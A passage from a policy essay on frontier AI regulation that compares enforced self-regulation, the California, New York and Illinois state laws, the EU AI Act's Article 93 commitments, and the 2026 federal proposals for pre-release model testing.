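- to assess a model's dangerous capabilities
- to take measures against the risks

Several developers were already doing these things when the first state laws passed. CSIS adds that a company that prefers a flexible framework doesn't necessarily want to do less about safety.

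The record on keeping promises is much weaker. On 16 September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026). The groups called voluntary transparency progress but said it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked Congress to have the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards. They also wanted independent audits and freedom for states to exceed the federal minimum.

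### Enforced self-regulation

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to use companies' knowledge without relying on their goodwill. Under the scheme in his 1982 article *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the government would order each company to write rules suited to its own operations. A regulator would approve the rules or send them back if they were too weak, and citizens' groups could comment before it decided. Each company would set up an independent internal inspection group, and government inspectors would mainly check that this group was doing its job. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence.

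The combined approach binds every firm in the class, like a general rule, but sets terms that fit each firm, as a negotiated agreement would.

Braithwaite expected companies to take rules more seriously if they had written them, and to update them faster than a legislature could. He also warned that the regulator would have to approve a great many rulebooks, that companies would try to write rules that were easy to evade, and that nobody could fully guarantee that inspectors on the company's payroll would be independent.

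With ten frontier developers, the number of rulebooks would be manageable. Evasion would be a bigger problem, because a regulator needs considerable expertise to recognise a weak test.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which proposes that regulators start with persuasion and move up through warnings, fines and criminal penalties to revoking the company's licence. Most cases should end in the early stages, but only because the company believes the regulator could use the most severe penalties. American officials who deal with AI developers can use persuasion and publicity but have very few stronger measures.

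Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and to have the same right to sue. That would guard against regulatory capture, since a regulator friendly to the company could no longer drop a case quietly. OpenAI's memorandum with California gives outsiders no such right.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is close to Braithwaite's design but leaves out the approval stage. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how the company assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and handles the risks of internal use.

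No official has to judge whether the framework is adequate, so a company can comply fully with a weak one. The law also requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an outside audit.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the law's main duties cover. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or $1 million roughly every ninety seconds. A single fine will therefore deter few companies, though a court could count several violations. The greater risk for a company is probably that a public finding against it would help people who sue it for other reasons.

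*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. That seems right, because the law's text leaves much open. If the attorney general treats vague frameworks as violations, companies will have to write clearer ones.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar pattern and takes effect in January 2027. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies and could build up expertise.

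Illinois went further in 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which requires outside audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law may show whether an audit requirement changes much when the company still writes the framework that the auditor checks.

### The EU's code and Article 93

The EU combines a general rule with two kinds of negotiated terms. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to do so. Independent experts wrote it over several drafts, with comments from about a thousand participants, including the developers.

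Developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A developer that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still has the same legal duties as the signatories and has to show by other means that it meets them, which solves much of the non-signer problem.

Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission negotiate binding commitments with a single developer. If the Commission has serious and well-founded concerns about a model's risks, it can ask the developer to reduce them, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making such a request, its AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision and close the matter.

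The developer negotiates knowing that the Commission could otherwise order it to withdraw the model, which is a much more definite threat than a bill in Congress. The fines are also larger than California's, reaching up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $10 billion for a company the size of Alphabet. The Act's list of offences explicitly mentions measures that the Commission has requested but not commitments that a company has offered, so a company that broke its commitments might dispute this point in court.

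These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, so Article 93 has been available for only four months and has no real record yet. European competition law has used a similar procedure for much longer. One case shows both its strength and its weakness. In 2009 Microsoft made a binding commitment to show Windows users in Europe a screen offering a choice of web browsers. From May 2011 to July 2012 the screen was missing from some versions of Windows, and about 15 million users never saw it. In December 2011 Microsoft had reported that it was complying. It blamed the omission on a technical error, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million.

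The fine was large because the promise was binding, and the Commission didn't have to prove the original competition case. But the Commission had relied on the company's own report, and anyone with a new computer could have seen that the screen was missing. A broken promise about an unreleased AI model would be far harder to notice.

Competition law also requires the Commission to publish a summary of the commitments and invite comments before it accepts them. Article 93 has no such requirement, so rivals and the public may learn the terms only afterwards, if at all.

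### Rules for companies instead of models

A general rule must define whom it covers, and most laws have done so by the amount of computing used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan show that this amount is getting harder to define. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, and the repeated work might or might not count. Developers also use one model to generate training data for another. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, the next model might be more capable and still fall below the threshold.

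Two states could answer these questions differently, so a model could count as frontier in one and not in the other. Companies could also arrange their accounts to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would then have to audit training runs to catch them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. US law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their risky products change quickly. Regulating AI developers this way would also let the law address dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or leaking a secret training method.

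A spending threshold would miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, and a foreign company's spending may be hard to verify. Senate Bill 53 partly combines the two methods, since its main duties depend on both computing and revenue.

This approach suits agreements particularly well because, once a statute has listed the companies, a regulator can work out with each one how it will meet the general duties.

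### Federal proposals for testing before release

In 2026 several people proposed that the federal government test frontier models before their release. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, and Anthropic published a framework eight days later. Khan's comparison shows that they differ mainly in whether the government could block a release. OpenAI would make the evaluation compulsory but would not let the evaluator block a release, and a developer could release its model if testing ran past a deadline. Under Anthropic's proposal, which was modelled on aviation regulation, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

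Khan's other criticism of OpenAI's blueprint is that it would replace state laws with a federal system that depends on tests and trained assessors that don't yet exist. If Congress cancelled the state laws before that system was ready, there could be years with neither. Even agreeing on definitions can take a long time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

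The question of whether to override state AI laws held up Congress for much of the year. In June Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, again combined with an override of state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

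Those talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Six companies signed the White House accord the same day. A Republican objection then blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

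By early December there were three substantial bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws, a marked change from June.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | None, and the developer can proceed after a deadline |
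| Anthropic's framework | A testing system modelled on aviation | Government can block or reverse a release |
| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Commerce secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (House) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

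Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, and developers would be liable for harm their models caused to others through unintended actions. The Act would also let CAISI require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep to them. That is close to enforced self-regulation, since the company would propose a number and the government could enforce it.

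The bill has only one Republican sponsor, and Trump has opposed robust regulation. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after passage, but most of the bill's duties would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those duties would begin in September 2028, several generations of models later.

Agreements could fill that gap. CAISI already has testing agreements with five developers, and it could renegotiate them to include the access the statute would later require. A developer would have less reason to refuse than it has now, because refusing would only postpone the duty and its rivals would soon face the same one.
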